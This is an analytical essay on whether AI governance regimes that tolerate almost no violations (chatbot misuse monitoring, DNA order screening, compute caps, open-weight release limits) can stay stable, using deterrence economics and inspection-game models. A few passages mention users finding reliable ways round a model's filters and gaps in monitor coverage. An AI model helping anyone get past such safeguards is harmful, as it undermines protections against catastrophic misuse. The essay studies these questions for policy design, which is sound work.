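# Can AI safety regimes that need near-perfect compliance stay stable?

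## What is a near-perfect-compliance regime, and which AI safety proposals depend on one?

A near-perfect-compliance regime is a set of rules that achieves its purpose only if there are almost no violations. Most laws achieve theirs despite regular violations. Speed limits save lives although drivers break them every day, and tax systems raise money although some people cheat. Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) can tolerate fewer violations, because they guard against harms that one person, company or state could cause by breaking the rule once, such as a pandemic started with a chatbot's help.

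Many of these proposals aim to prevent *misuse*, the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or state to cause serious harm. A *violation* is any act that breaks the regime's rules, whether or not it is misuse. For example, a company that trains a model above a legal size limit commits a violation even if it intends no harm.

Regimes limit violations in two ways. *Deterrence* keeps people from breaking a rule by making them expect a sanction. *Prevention* makes a violation impossible or harder to carry out. Both depend on *enforcement*, the ongoing work of inspecting for violations, detecting them, and sanctioning or blocking them. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) gives examples of all three. For prevention, the company runs filters that block answers that look unsafe. It also suspends accounts and in egregious cases may notify the police, which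 deters people who mind those consequences. Automated monitors and human reviewers carry out the enforcement. Prevention therefore needs staff and money every year, much as punishment does.

### The arithmetic of a single violation

Halving speeding roughly halves the deaths it causes, so even patchy enforcement of speed limits saves some lives. Other rules forbid an act that could be catastrophic the first time anyone commits it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar distinction in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* between technologies that let a few people cause mass destruction and those that do damage through many small acts, such as fossil fuels.

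For the catastrophic kind, suppose that N actors are capable of the violation, that each has a probability q of committing it in any given year, and that they act independently. One actor gets through one year without a violation with probability 1 − q. All N of them get through T years with probability (1 − q)^(NT), so the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − q)^(NT).

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation survives once many of its members can destroy it.

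If each of 10,000 capable actors has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the rule each year, the expected number of violations over ten years is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 9.5%. With 1,000,000 actors, the expected number is ten and the chance of at least one is 99.995%, although in both cases 99.9999% of the actors obey the rule in any given year.

If each violation succeeds with probability h, then qh replaces q in the formula. For a million actors over ten years, the results are as follows.

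| Yearly chance of violation per actor (q) | Expected violations | Chance of at least one violation | Chance of at least one success if h = 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 99.995% | 63% |
| 1 in 2 million | 5 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Halving q from one in a million prevents half the violations and lengthens the average wait for the first one from about one year to two, but it barely changes the chance that at least one happens. An enforcer who wants a good chance of seeing no violations gets most of the benefit only at the bottom of the table. No fixed compliance rate makes a regime near-perfect, because the rate it needs depends on how many actors are capable, how often they would succeed, and how long the rule has to hold.

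Deterrence lowers q. Prevention lowers h, or lowers N by keeping people from becoming capable. Advances in AI raise N. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" capability threshold for biology when it could give meaningful help to novices with basic training, who would not have counted towards N before.

Nobody has measured N or q well. As a rough stand-in for N, Sotos counted the scientists with five or more publications on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015 and found about 180,000. If q is one in a million per person per year, the median wait for a group of that size is under four years. The technique they would need is hypothetical, though, so this estimate multiplies a guess about a future N by a guess about q. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) applies the same q to 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to collapse civilisation, which gives a median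 wait of 231 years. For 30,000, the median is 23 years. The useful result is that the median wait is inversely proportional to N for any small q.

Independence is probably the weakest assumption. Suppose violations come in waves, with q at zero in nine decades out of ten and at ten times its usual value in the tenth, so its average is unchanged. With a million actors and an average q of one in a million, the chance of any violation in a given decade drops from near certainty to about 10%, but the bad decade brings around a hundred. An enforcer would see no violations for a long time and then more than it could handle. Violations can also spread by imitation. Bostrom expects a first attack to draw others' attention to the act, which would raise the chance of a second violation without changing the chance of the first. Success can be correlated too, because a trick that gets one user past a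 model's safeguards will often work for others.

An average q can also hide a few determined people. If each of a million actors has a one-in-a-million chance of acting this year, the chance of at least one violation is 63%. If one of them is certain to act and the rest never would, the average is the same but the chance is 100%. Sotos notes that in his own model, a single capable actor with a probability of one makes the outcome certain.

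### AI proposals, from the most to the least forgiving

Few AI safety proposals state how many violations they could survive. The reader usually has to infer this from how the proposal works.

**Monitored access to closed models.** A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can monitor how people use it and cut off their access. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that stopping biological misuse takes "near perfection" and that 99% would not be sufficient.

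A monitor can miss most individual messages and still catch someone using a model to build a weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports OpenAI's finding that building a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained interaction with a model. OpenAI therefore looks for prolonged patterns of malicious use. If a project needs 100 exchanges and each has an independent 5% chance of alerting the monitor, the chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The calculation fails if the misses are correlated, as they would be for a user who has found a reliable way round the filter. It also covers only one company. OpenAI acknowledges that other organisations may not take the same precautions, and if one developer blocks a user, that user can try another.

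Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by checking the requested sequence against known pathogens and toxins, and by checking who the customer is. A US policy of 5 November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-sciences money to buy only from suppliers that screen every order of 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) or more. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy does not cover privately funded buyers, and that suppliers that serve only those buyers have little reason to pay for screening.

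Nucleic acid synthesis screening needs high compliance among suppliers, because a malicious buyer has to find only one that does not screen. An open letter of June 2026 calls for legislation to make screening mandatory, which implies that its signatories do not expect every supplier to screen voluntarily. The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page by FAI, which co-organised the letter. Foreign suppliers are another gap. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that conditions on access to the US market could spread screening abroad without a treaty, which assumes that foreign suppliers want American customers.

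A single missed order is less serious than a supplier that never screens, because the buyer still has to turn the DNA into a working pathogen and release it. The same is true of a lapse in model monitoring. If monitoring stops nine projects in ten, and screening independently stops nine in ten of the remainder, only 1% get through both, so neither layer has to be near-perfect alone as long as they do not tend to miss the same projects.

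A **cap on training compute** limits the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The proposal, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would also forbid clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Frontier development takes thousands of chips, so hiding twenty would break the rule but have little effect.

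That margin does not last. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. If that continued, a training run that takes 4,000 chips today would need about 16 in five years, and the draft leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. They therefore want restrictions on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from the same observation, that data and algorithms can still improve when only compute is limited.

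They also say explicitly that the share of chips being monitored is the wrong measure, because the risk depends on the absolute number that are not. If there were ten million AI chips, 99% coverage would leave 100,000 unmonitored. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes making compute limits legally binding in signatory countries and using export controls to keep advanced hardware from other countries. The plan does not rely on those other countries complying, and it works as long as they cannot get the chips elsewhere.

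**Restrictions on releasing open-weight models.** Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without the developer's supervision. Only a modest number of developers could break a rule against releasing a dangerous one, but a single breach is permanent because nobody can recall the weights (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). One such release raises N in the formula for every kind of misuse that the model assists, and the increase can be large. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million monthly downloads from one site.

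*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, under which a model that cannot be released safely "must not be released at all." For such models, the proposal works only if every capable developer holds back. For models in lower tiers, partial compliance still has value. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models an open release whose built-in safeguards a skilled user can remove but which still deter opportunistic users. These safeguards are worth having when the misuse they deter, plus any reduction in irreversible harm, outweighs the friction they impose on defenders and the benefits that legitimate users lose. The same reasoning applies to speed limits, and it suits models whose misuse does limited damage each time.

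Scher and colleagues intend their cap as part of an international halt on progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They worry mainly about losing control of such a system, and secondarily about its misuse. They write that a halt "must extend to all countries", because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. A less complete halt would only delay superintelligence. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that one the United States and China observed without enforcing it on others would probably gain a couple of years.

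Even if few actors are capable of a violation, each must be very reliable, because the halt may have to last for decades. With 20 capable states and companies over 30 years, keeping the chance of any violation below 5% requires q, each actor's yearly chance of a violation, to be less than one in 10,000. This calculation treats every violation as a catastrophe, and experts disagree about whether it would be. If one violation in ten would end in disaster, q could be about ten times higher, but governments under military and commercial pressure would still find that standard hard to meet.

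### The problem with success

The formula treats q as constant for T years, but in practice enforcement has to keep it low. Enforcement depends on people who mostly see what the regime has failed to stop. Because a working regime prevents nearly all violations, the public has less reason to support an inspectorate, legislatures have less reason to fund it, and inspectors have few real cases to learn from.

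These regimes depend on continued funding and political support. NTI notes that the standards agency which is to verify DNA screeners has its duties "subject to the availability of funding", and that a future administration can revise the whole policy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes substantial political will, and it is unclear where that will would come from after fifteen years without an incident. Even a small initial risk grows quickly if enforcement weakens. If a million actors each have a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation in the first year, and that chance doubles every year, the chance of at least one violation within ten years is 64%, compared with 1% if the yearly chance stayed constant.

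The opposite argument is that as violations become rarer, an enforcer with a fixed number of investigators can give each one more attention, which raises the risk to each violator. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, describe situations that can settle at either a high or a low rate of violation. In these situations, a higher probability of punishment can move the rate from high to low, leaving less punishment to carry out. Their result requires offenders who are "sufficiently deterrable".

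## Can the threat of punishment deter everyone?

Economists treat the decision to break a rule as a gamble. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a paper first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when it offers them more expected utility than any other use of their time and resources. In the simplest version, b is the gain from a violation, p is the detection probability and F is the sanction, all in the same units. Someone who is indifferent to risk violates when

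b > pF.

If the sanction is 100 and the enforcer catches half of all violators, anyone who would gain more than 50 goes ahead.

In this model, the state moves first, choosing the p and F that minimise the combined cost of the offences, of catching and convicting offenders, and of punishing them. It then holds p at that level whatever people do, so the model assumes away any difficulty caused by rare violations. Rare violations even save money, because spending in Becker's simplest cost function depends on the number of convictions, which is p times the number of offences. A state with no offences can therefore keep p high at no cost. This roughly fits detectives, who start work when somebody reports a burglary, but it fits inspectors poorly, because if they have to visit a thousand data centres to keep p at 50%, they must do so even when every one is obeying the rules. The enforcer in the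 model also never decides to stop inspecting after years of clean inspections.

Becker describes one way the probability of conviction, p, can fall. A government can save money on police by lowering p, and it can keep the expected punishment, pF, unchanged by raising the punishment, F, in proportion. Becker therefore expects continuous political pressure to spend less on enforcement and to punish the few convicted offenders more harshly.

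### How many violations should a state allow?

Becker asked "how many offenses should be permitted", and his answer is usually more than zero. Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* that crime causes losses but so does fighting it, so the total loss is smallest when some crime remains.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, argue that when the punishment is a fine, it is best to check rarely enough that the expected fine is less than the harm, so some people violate. If the expected fine equalled the harm, the last people deterred would be those whose gain is about as large as the harm they would do. Checking slightly less often would save money, and letting these people violate would do society almost no net harm. With prison sentences, the best expected punishment can be below or above the harm, because deterring more people also means paying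 to imprison fewer.

This argument is much weaker when a violation could kill thousands of people, because the violator's gain is rarely close to the harm. But enforcement still costs money. A government that weighs costs this way stops hiring inspectors when the next one would cost more than the harm they are expected to prevent, and some violators may remain at that point.

### The last few violators

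People differ in how much they stand to gain from breaking the rules. Suppose these gains follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, so that most are small and a few are large. If violators face a penalty F with probability p, the share of people whose gain exceeds the expected sanction is e^(−pF/10). With F = 100 and p = 0.5, that share is 0.67%. This leaves about 6,700 violators in a population of a million, even though most regulators would be pleased with 99.33% compliance.

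| Share who violate | Expected sanction needed (pF) | Detection probability needed if F = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23 | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 46 | 46% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 69 | 69% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92 | 92% |
| 1 in 1 million | 138 | Out of reach |

Each tenfold cut in violations requires another 23 units of expected sanction, but the probability of detection, p, cannot exceed 1. Even if detection were certain, one actor in 22,000 (45 in a million) would still violate the rules.

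The exponential curve is only a convenient guess, and the real one could be much worse. Gains could have the same mean but a fatter tail, so that the share of people with a gain above x is (5/x)² for any x of at least 5. An expected sanction of 50 would then leave 1% violating, close to the 0.67% under the exponential curve, but getting down to one in a million would take an expected sanction of 5,000. A regulator who saw 99% compliance would have little idea which curve applied.

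In another respect the calculation is too pessimistic, because it assumes everyone would violate if there were no sanction. St. John, Dorward and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* that many people obey laws even when their chance of punishment is close to zero. If only one person in 100 would ever consider the violation, and gains within that group follow the exponential curve, an expected sanction of 92 is enough to reduce violators to one person in a million, which is just feasible with F = 100.

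Errors by the enforcer, by contrast, weaken deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell explain that wrongful punishment does this, just as wrongful acquittal does, because obeying the rule then gives less protection from punishment. If the enforcer gets 10% of cases wrong in each direction, the effective threshold falls from pF to 0.8pF. In the example with p = 0.5, the share who violate rises from 0.67% to 1.8%.

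In theory, an enforcer who cannot raise the detection probability p can raise the penalty F instead. With F = 1,000, a detection probability of 14% gets the exponential population down to one violator in a million. But a fine cannot take more than the violator has, and few companies could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Polinsky and Shavell note that this limit favours punishing a dangerous act over punishing the harm that may follow. If the act leads to harm one time in ten, the sanction for the act can be a tenth as large as the sanction for the harm and deter just as well. A cap on training compute follows this approach. A regime meant to prevent the first catastrophe would have to punish the act in any case, because punishing the harm would come too late.

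### Certainty and severity

In Becker's model, doubling p has the same effect on a risk-neutral person as doubling F. Real offenders seem to respond much more to p. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin reviews the research and concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters people far more than the severity of the punishment that follows. Chalfin and McCrary (2017) review the economics literature in *Criminal Deterrence* and likewise find considerable evidence that crime responds to police, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment.

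The studies of sentence severity that Nagin finds most convincing report small effects on crime or none. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who were tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offense. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on homicide. Penalties for most crimes rise steeply when an offender turns 18, yet in Florida offending barely fell at that age.

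There is some evidence that the threat of a longer sentence does deter crime. An Italian pardon released prisoners early but suspended the rest of their sentences, to be served if they reoffended. A study of the pardon found that a 10% longer suspended sentence was associated with 7.4% fewer convictions. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that reviewed the study, points out that prisoners with shorter suspended sentences had also spent longer in overcrowded prisons, which may have made them more likely to reoffend.

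The evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime is stronger. In a randomised experiment, doubling police patrols at crime hot spots reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which visible patrols do less to prevent, changed less. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", whose presence persuades people not to try, and that better investigations probably add little deterrence.

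But better identification of offenders can greatly reduce crime. Anker, Doleac and Landersø's *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders* studied a large expansion of Denmark's DNA database and found that registering offenders cut reoffending within a year by up to 42%. It estimates that a 1% rise in the probability of detection reduces crime by more than 2%.

These are good results for crime policy, but near-perfect compliance needs violations to fall by factors of hundreds or thousands, and a 42% fall is less than a factor of two. If the Danish relationship held at exactly 2% over the whole range, which nobody has tested, raising the detection probability from 10% to 100% would cut violations a hundredfold. But getting from one violator in 100 to one in a million requires a ten-thousandfold cut.

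People also respond to the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real one. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) cites a study in which differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. It also cites a suggestion that risks below roughly 30% have little or no effect on behaviour. If that threshold is approximately right, a sanction of 1,000 with a 14% chance of detection would fail in practice, even though it works in the model. Exaggerating the risk deters people only temporarily. In one case Tyler describes, a publicised crackdown on drunk driving reduced offending until the public realised that the true risk was still low, and offending then returned to its earlier level.

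Nearly all of this research concerns ordinary crime, and companies may be easier to deter. Tyler notes that deterrence works for economically motivated crimes such as burglary but poorly for crimes people commit in the heat of the moment. A company deciding whether to exceed a compute cap has lawyers, assets and time to think. But it may also expect an enormous gain, which would put it among the few actors that are hardest to deter.

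### People whom threats do not reach

Courts can do very little to threaten a person who expects to die in an attack. Tyler reports that people do not usually decide whether to engage in terrorism by weighing what they stand to gain or lose, and that traditional deterrence is not an effective way to end it, though he describes the research as not well developed. St. John and colleagues add other people who are hard to deter, many of whom know the penalty well: those who feel they have no choice, such as people who hunt illegally for food, and those who break a law to protest against it.

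Others expect that nobody will identify them, and they are often right. Police often clear fewer than 15% of property crimes, according to Arnold Ventures, a US foundation. The Danish database deterred people whose DNA was already in it, but it would not have worried a first-time offender in the same way. Similarly, someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account for a developer to trace or suspend.

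Sanctions also fail to deter if no court can impose them. A person or company in a country that refuses to enforce the rule faces an F of zero, even if investigators elsewhere can prove what happened. Other governments may still have some leverage through trade or threats against the host state, but that deterrence depends on relations between states.

Finally, some people break rules without meaning to. Monaghan (2022), in *Idealizations and Ideal Policing*, argues that eliminating opportunistic violations would not produce the full compliance that philosophers often assume in theories of an ideally just society. His main example is traffic law. Driving perfectly is difficult, and wide roads encourage even conscientious motorists to speed. He also argues that the traffic code is so complicated that everyone who drives violates it.

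Better rules help only up to a point. Monaghan argues that vague rules leave honest people to disagree about what they forbid, while precise ones become unwieldy and forbid innocent behaviour. Even "moral angels", who always want to do the right thing, would argue over whether someone outside a shop was loitering, and an official would have to settle it. He accepts theories that assume people are more willing to behave well than they are, for example by resisting the temptation to steal, but objects when theorists also assume abilities people lack, such as foreseeing every case in advance.

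Developers who intend to follow AI rules can still break them by misreading them or by accident. Even with a limit of 10^24 operations, two honest engineers could disagree about whether it includes the computing used to generate training data. A ban on releasing any model that "cannot be released safely" leaves far more to judgement. Suppose each of 20 developers intends to comply but has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking a rule by accident in any year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one violation is 45%.

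Accidental violations will often be less dangerous than deliberate ones, since a developer who miscounts probably ends up only slightly over the limit. Punishment can also reduce accidents, because people who fear it take more care. Polinsky and Shavell warn that fear of a mistaken finding of fault can make people too careful. But no punishment can prevent every mistake, and a clear ruling in advance does more than a larger fine to stop an engineer who has misread the rule from breaking it.

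### Prevention, and the people violators depend on

Suppose one person in 100,000 cannot be deterred by any threat, and everyone else follows the exponential curve. An expected sanction of 138 then leaves about 11 violators in a million people: ten who cannot be deterred and one who can. Doubling the sanction removes only the deterrable one. Prevention that stops nine in ten of those 11 attempts leaves about one success, and it works regardless of motive. For example, software that blocks oversized training runs stops both careless and dishonest engineers.

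This is why a regime that can tolerate almost no violations has to shift effort from punishment to prevention as it approaches its goal, which is expensive. St. John and colleagues describe how conservation authorities try to reduce opportunities for poaching by changing the places where it happens, and how hard this is in huge parks with too few rangers. AI regulators may find prevention easier when a dangerous project has to go through a few data centres or suppliers, and harder once the necessary tools are on ordinary computers.

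Even if a fanatic can't be deterred, the threat of punishment can still prevent an attack by deterring the people the fanatic depends on. Many dangerous projects need technicians, money and equipment, and the people who provide these usually have something to lose. A company that sells DNA or rents out computing power, for example, has a known address and a business to protect. The threat of penalties gives it a reason to check its customers before serving them.

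There is little direct evidence for this. Boston's Operation Ceasefire, a campaign against gang shootings, included enforcement against people who supplied guns to youth gangs. It also warned gang members that any serious violence would bring every available legal penalty on the whole gang. Nagin reports that evaluations of programmes modelled on these warnings reached varied conclusions, and that early claims of very large effects in one city were later replaced by much more modest ones. Because Boston used both tactics together, its results could not show how much the pressure on suppliers contributed.

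The reply also depends on how many people a project needs. If each helper independently has a 50% chance of refusing or alerting the authorities, a project that needs five helpers goes ahead about 3% of the time, and a project that needs one goes ahead half the time. Leaders who recruit only fellow believers will do better than this, and so will buyers who can keep trying suppliers until one says yes. AI may weaken the reply further, because a novice who can get help from a model instead of a trained biologist needs one fewer person who might refuse.

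## Why would an inspector keep inspecting if nobody cheats?

In Becker's model, the state commits to a detection probability in advance. Real inspectors can cut back when they find few violations. An *inspection game* models that choice. One side decides whether to violate a rule and the other whether to pay for an inspection, each without knowing the other's decision. Researchers developed these games in the 1960s to study cheating on arms-control treaties, as Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang recount in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), and have since applied them to tax audits, pollution and smuggling.

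### How the game works

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) uses a simple version with four quantities. An actor who violates the rule gains g. An inspection costs the inspector k and reveals any violation. If there is one, the violator receives a punishment p and the inspector earns a reward r. (The letter p now stands for the punishment, which was F in Becker's model.) The punishment is larger than the gain, and the reward is larger than the cost of inspecting.

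Suppose g = 10, p = 100, k = 1 and r = 100. Each cell below gives the actor's payoff and then the inspector's.

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor violates** | g − p, r − k (−90, 99) | g, 0 (10, 0) |
| **Actor complies** | 0, −k (0, −1) | 0, 0 |

If everyone complies, each inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and brings no benefit, so the inspector stops. Any actor can then gain 10 by violating, at no risk. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side would change alone, so full compliance isn't one. Universal violation isn't one either, because the inspector would inspect everybody and the actors would go back to complying. In every cell of the table, one side would do better by switching.

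The only equilibrium is one in which both sides mix their choices. Let s be the share of actors who violate and c the share whom the inspector inspects. An inspection costs k and earns r with probability s, so its expected value is sr − k. If that is positive, the inspector inspects everyone, and if it is negative, the inspector inspects no one. Anything in between requires sr − k = 0, so

s = k/r.

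An actor who violates expects g − cp. If that is positive everyone violates, and if it is negative no one does, so a mixture requires

c = g/p.

In the example, 1% of actors violate the rules and the inspector inspects 10% of all actors. With 10,000 actors, the inspector carries out 1,000 inspections and catches about ten of the 100 violations.

Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. If the legislature raises the punishment tenfold, to 1,000, the inspection rate falls to 1% and the violation rate stays at 1%. The heavier punishment deters violations at first, but the inspector then finds fewer and cuts back until violating is worth the risk again. Among 10,000 actors, inspections fall from 1,000 to 100 while violations stay at 100, so the inspector catches about one violator instead of about ten.

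Raising the inspector's reward, by contrast, reduces violations. With the original punishment and r = 1,000,000, the inspector still inspects 10% of actors, but only one actor in a million violates.

### How much does the inspector stand to lose?

The reward r is best understood as how much better off the inspector is for discovering a violation than for missing it. An inspector who felt the whole loss from a pandemic would have a very large r, but few do. If society's loss is a million times the cost of an inspection and the inspector feels a ten-thousandth of it, through conscience or fear for their career, then r is 100 and 1% of actors violate.

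Inspectors also have to discover cheating in time. An inspector who finds an illegal training run halfway through may avert the harm, but one who finds it after the developer has published the model's weights averts very little. When discovery comes that late, r might be small even for an inspector who cares only about the harm.

Making inspections cheaper lowers the violation rate just as effectively as raising the stakes, because the rate depends only on the ratio k/r. A developer whose software checks every message to a chatbot has little reason to skip any, since each check costs little. The problem is more serious for inspectors who have to send specialists to data centres. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also allow for inspections that miss violations. If each inspection finds only half of the violations, both rates in the example double, to 2% and 20%.

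The ratio also determines how many clean inspections an inspector should do before stopping. With r = 100, an inspection is worthwhile only if the inspector believes that more than 1% of actors violate the rules. An inspector who starts out considering every violation rate equally likely will estimate the rate at 1/(n + 2) after n clean inspections, so the estimate falls below 1% after 99. With r = 1,000,000, the inspector would continue for about a million inspections. An inspector who foresees how actors would react if inspections stopped has another reason to continue, but only if the actors would notice.

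### Tsebelis and the claim that penalties do not reduce crime

In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) accuses economists who follow Becker of a "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", which is treating a rational opponent as if it were the weather. Police, unlike the weather, react to other people's behavior, and they patrol less when drivers obey the speed limit. Tsebelis concludes that a heavier fine changes how often police enforce the limit but not how much drivers speed. Rewards for obeying the law fail for the same reason. He argues that to reduce violations, a government has to change the monitoring agency's payoffs.

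As evidence, Tsebelis pointed out that researchers had not clearly shown that heavier penalties reduce crime. This evidence was thin, and he called it indirect. Nagin later concluded that the severity of punishment deters crime much less than its certainty. That also fits Tsebelis's theory, but it fits equally well with offenders giving little thought to sentences. Unlike that explanation, Tsebelis's theory predicts that enforcement falls when penalties rise.

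Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, object that Tsebelis's result fails when the policy-maker moves first. They say that even when both sides move at once, it holds only if choices are discrete and changes in payoffs are small enough. For example, raising the punishment from 5 to 100 would matter in Tsebelis's game, because an actor who gains 10 from cheating can ignore a punishment of 5.

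The result also depends on who receives the fine. *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016) describes an employer who can pay to check whether an employee is working, and who keeps the employee's wage if they are found shirking. In equilibrium, the shirking rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the wage. The penalty is the lost wage, so a larger penalty does reduce shirking, because it gives the employer more reason to inspect.

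In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' model, the inspector likewise collects the fines and loses whatever an undiscovered violator gains. If inspections never miss a violation, the violation rate is k/(g + p), where k is the cost of an inspection, g is the violator's gain and p is the fine. With k = 1 and g = 10, raising the fine from 90 to 990 cuts the violation rate from 1% to 0.1%. Larger fines may therefore help somewhat in regulating large companies, but they do little in a regime aimed at people who could never pay them.

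Some violations are also much worse than others. In a model by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, actors choose how serious a violation to commit and face a proportional fine. The equilibrium determines only the average seriousness, so the same inspection rate is compatible with many trivial violations or a few grave ones. A tax authority may be able to accept that ambiguity, but inspectors trying to prevent a single catastrophe need to know which is happening.

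In an exchange with Tsebelis published as *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (1990), William Bianco objected that the inspector and the actor usually meet more than once. As Rauhut and Junker describe his argument, the actor can offer to comply as long as the inspector does not inspect. Both save money, and heavier punishments make the deal easier to sustain. Rauhut and Junker agree with Tsebelis that such deals are plausible only in small towns with few police officers and inhabitants.

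A regulator that watches 20 AI developers has few actors to track, much like an inspector in a small town. But it still has to find out when a developer breaks the deal, and without inspections a secret training run could go unnoticed for years. The deal seems more useful for violations that are visible without inspections, such as the public release of an open-weight model.

Tsebelis (1993) defended his result in *Penalty and Crime*, reporting that it also holds in two richer models, one with uncertainty on both sides and one with more than two options.

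### What people do in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction on 196 people, who made 5,880 decisions in total. The participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, and each potential thief had an inspector. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector spent 5 points on each inspection and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. The punishment for a caught thief was 6 points in the first 15 rounds and 25 points in the next 15, and a second experiment reversed the order.

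In theory, the heavier punishment should leave thefts at 50% and cut inspections from 83% to 20%. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds in each condition.

| | Predicted | Observed, punishment rising | Observed, punishment falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts, punishment of 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Thefts, punishment of 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspections, punishment of 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
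| Inspections, punishment of 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors inspected less when punishments were heavier, as Tsebelis expects, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts. Thefts also fell, contrary to the theory. With a punishment of 25 and an inspection rate above 30%, thieves lost money on average, yet between a third and a half of the participants still stole. With a punishment of 6, thieves made money on average, but about a third of the participants did not steal.

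Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people reason imperfectly. In their computer simulations, agents whose decisions were about half random behaved much like the participants in their experiment. They acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of randomness they chose. If they are right, deterrence in the experiment relied partly on inspectors failing to notice that they could inspect even less. A professional inspectorate might notice, because it would have statisticians, a budget to defend, and much more time than the experiment's 15 rounds.

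Nosenzo and colleagues had people play an inspection game repeatedly as employers and employees. An inspection cost the employer 15 points, working cost the employee 15, and the wage was 20. For a single round, theory predicts that employees will shirk 75% of the time and employers will inspect 75% of the time. The employers inspected 70% of the time, close to the prediction, but the employees shirked only about 46% of the time.

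Repetition may explain some of this, because it allows the two sides to cooperate. However, it cannot keep employees working every round without inspections. An employee who always works and is never inspected earns 20 points a round, the same as the employee expects to earn if cooperation breaks down. Shirking for one round earns 35, so the employee gains by shirking even if cooperation then breaks down. Nosenzo and colleagues show that cooperation without inspections can survive if the employer lets the employee shirk occasionally.

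The experimenters then let employers spend up to 5 points a round on a sanction or a bonus. Each point took 3 points from the employee as a sanction or gave them 3 as a bonus. A purely selfish employer would spend nothing on either. When employers could use these only after an inspection, shirking fell to 29% with either one. When they could use them without inspecting, bonuses cut shirking to 15%, while sanctions worked no better than before. Employers who had both options relied mainly on bonuses.

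These employers could tell from their own earnings whether the employee had worked, even without inspecting. An AI regulator has no such signal for a hidden violation. Bonuses also become more expensive as compliance improves, since every complier earns one, whereas a threat that works never has to be carried out. Rewarding 20 developers may be affordable, but rewarding a million users would be harder.

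Violation rates in both experiments were far higher than a regime that needs near-perfect compliance could tolerate. The lowest rate in either was 15%, so inspectors regularly had something to find. If the rate had been 1%, about three-quarters of inspectors who inspected in all 30 rounds of Rauhut and Junker's experiment would have found nothing. The experiments suggest that people keep inspecting more than their payoffs justify, at least for a while, but they don't show how people would behave after years of clean inspections.

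### Promising to inspect

The violation rate cannot fall below k/r in the basic game because the inspector decides each time whether inspecting is worth the cost. *Commitment* removes that decision. The inspector makes a binding promise, which the actor believes, to inspect at a set rate whatever the inspections find. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends Maschler's 1966 work on inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces the rate and the actor then responds.

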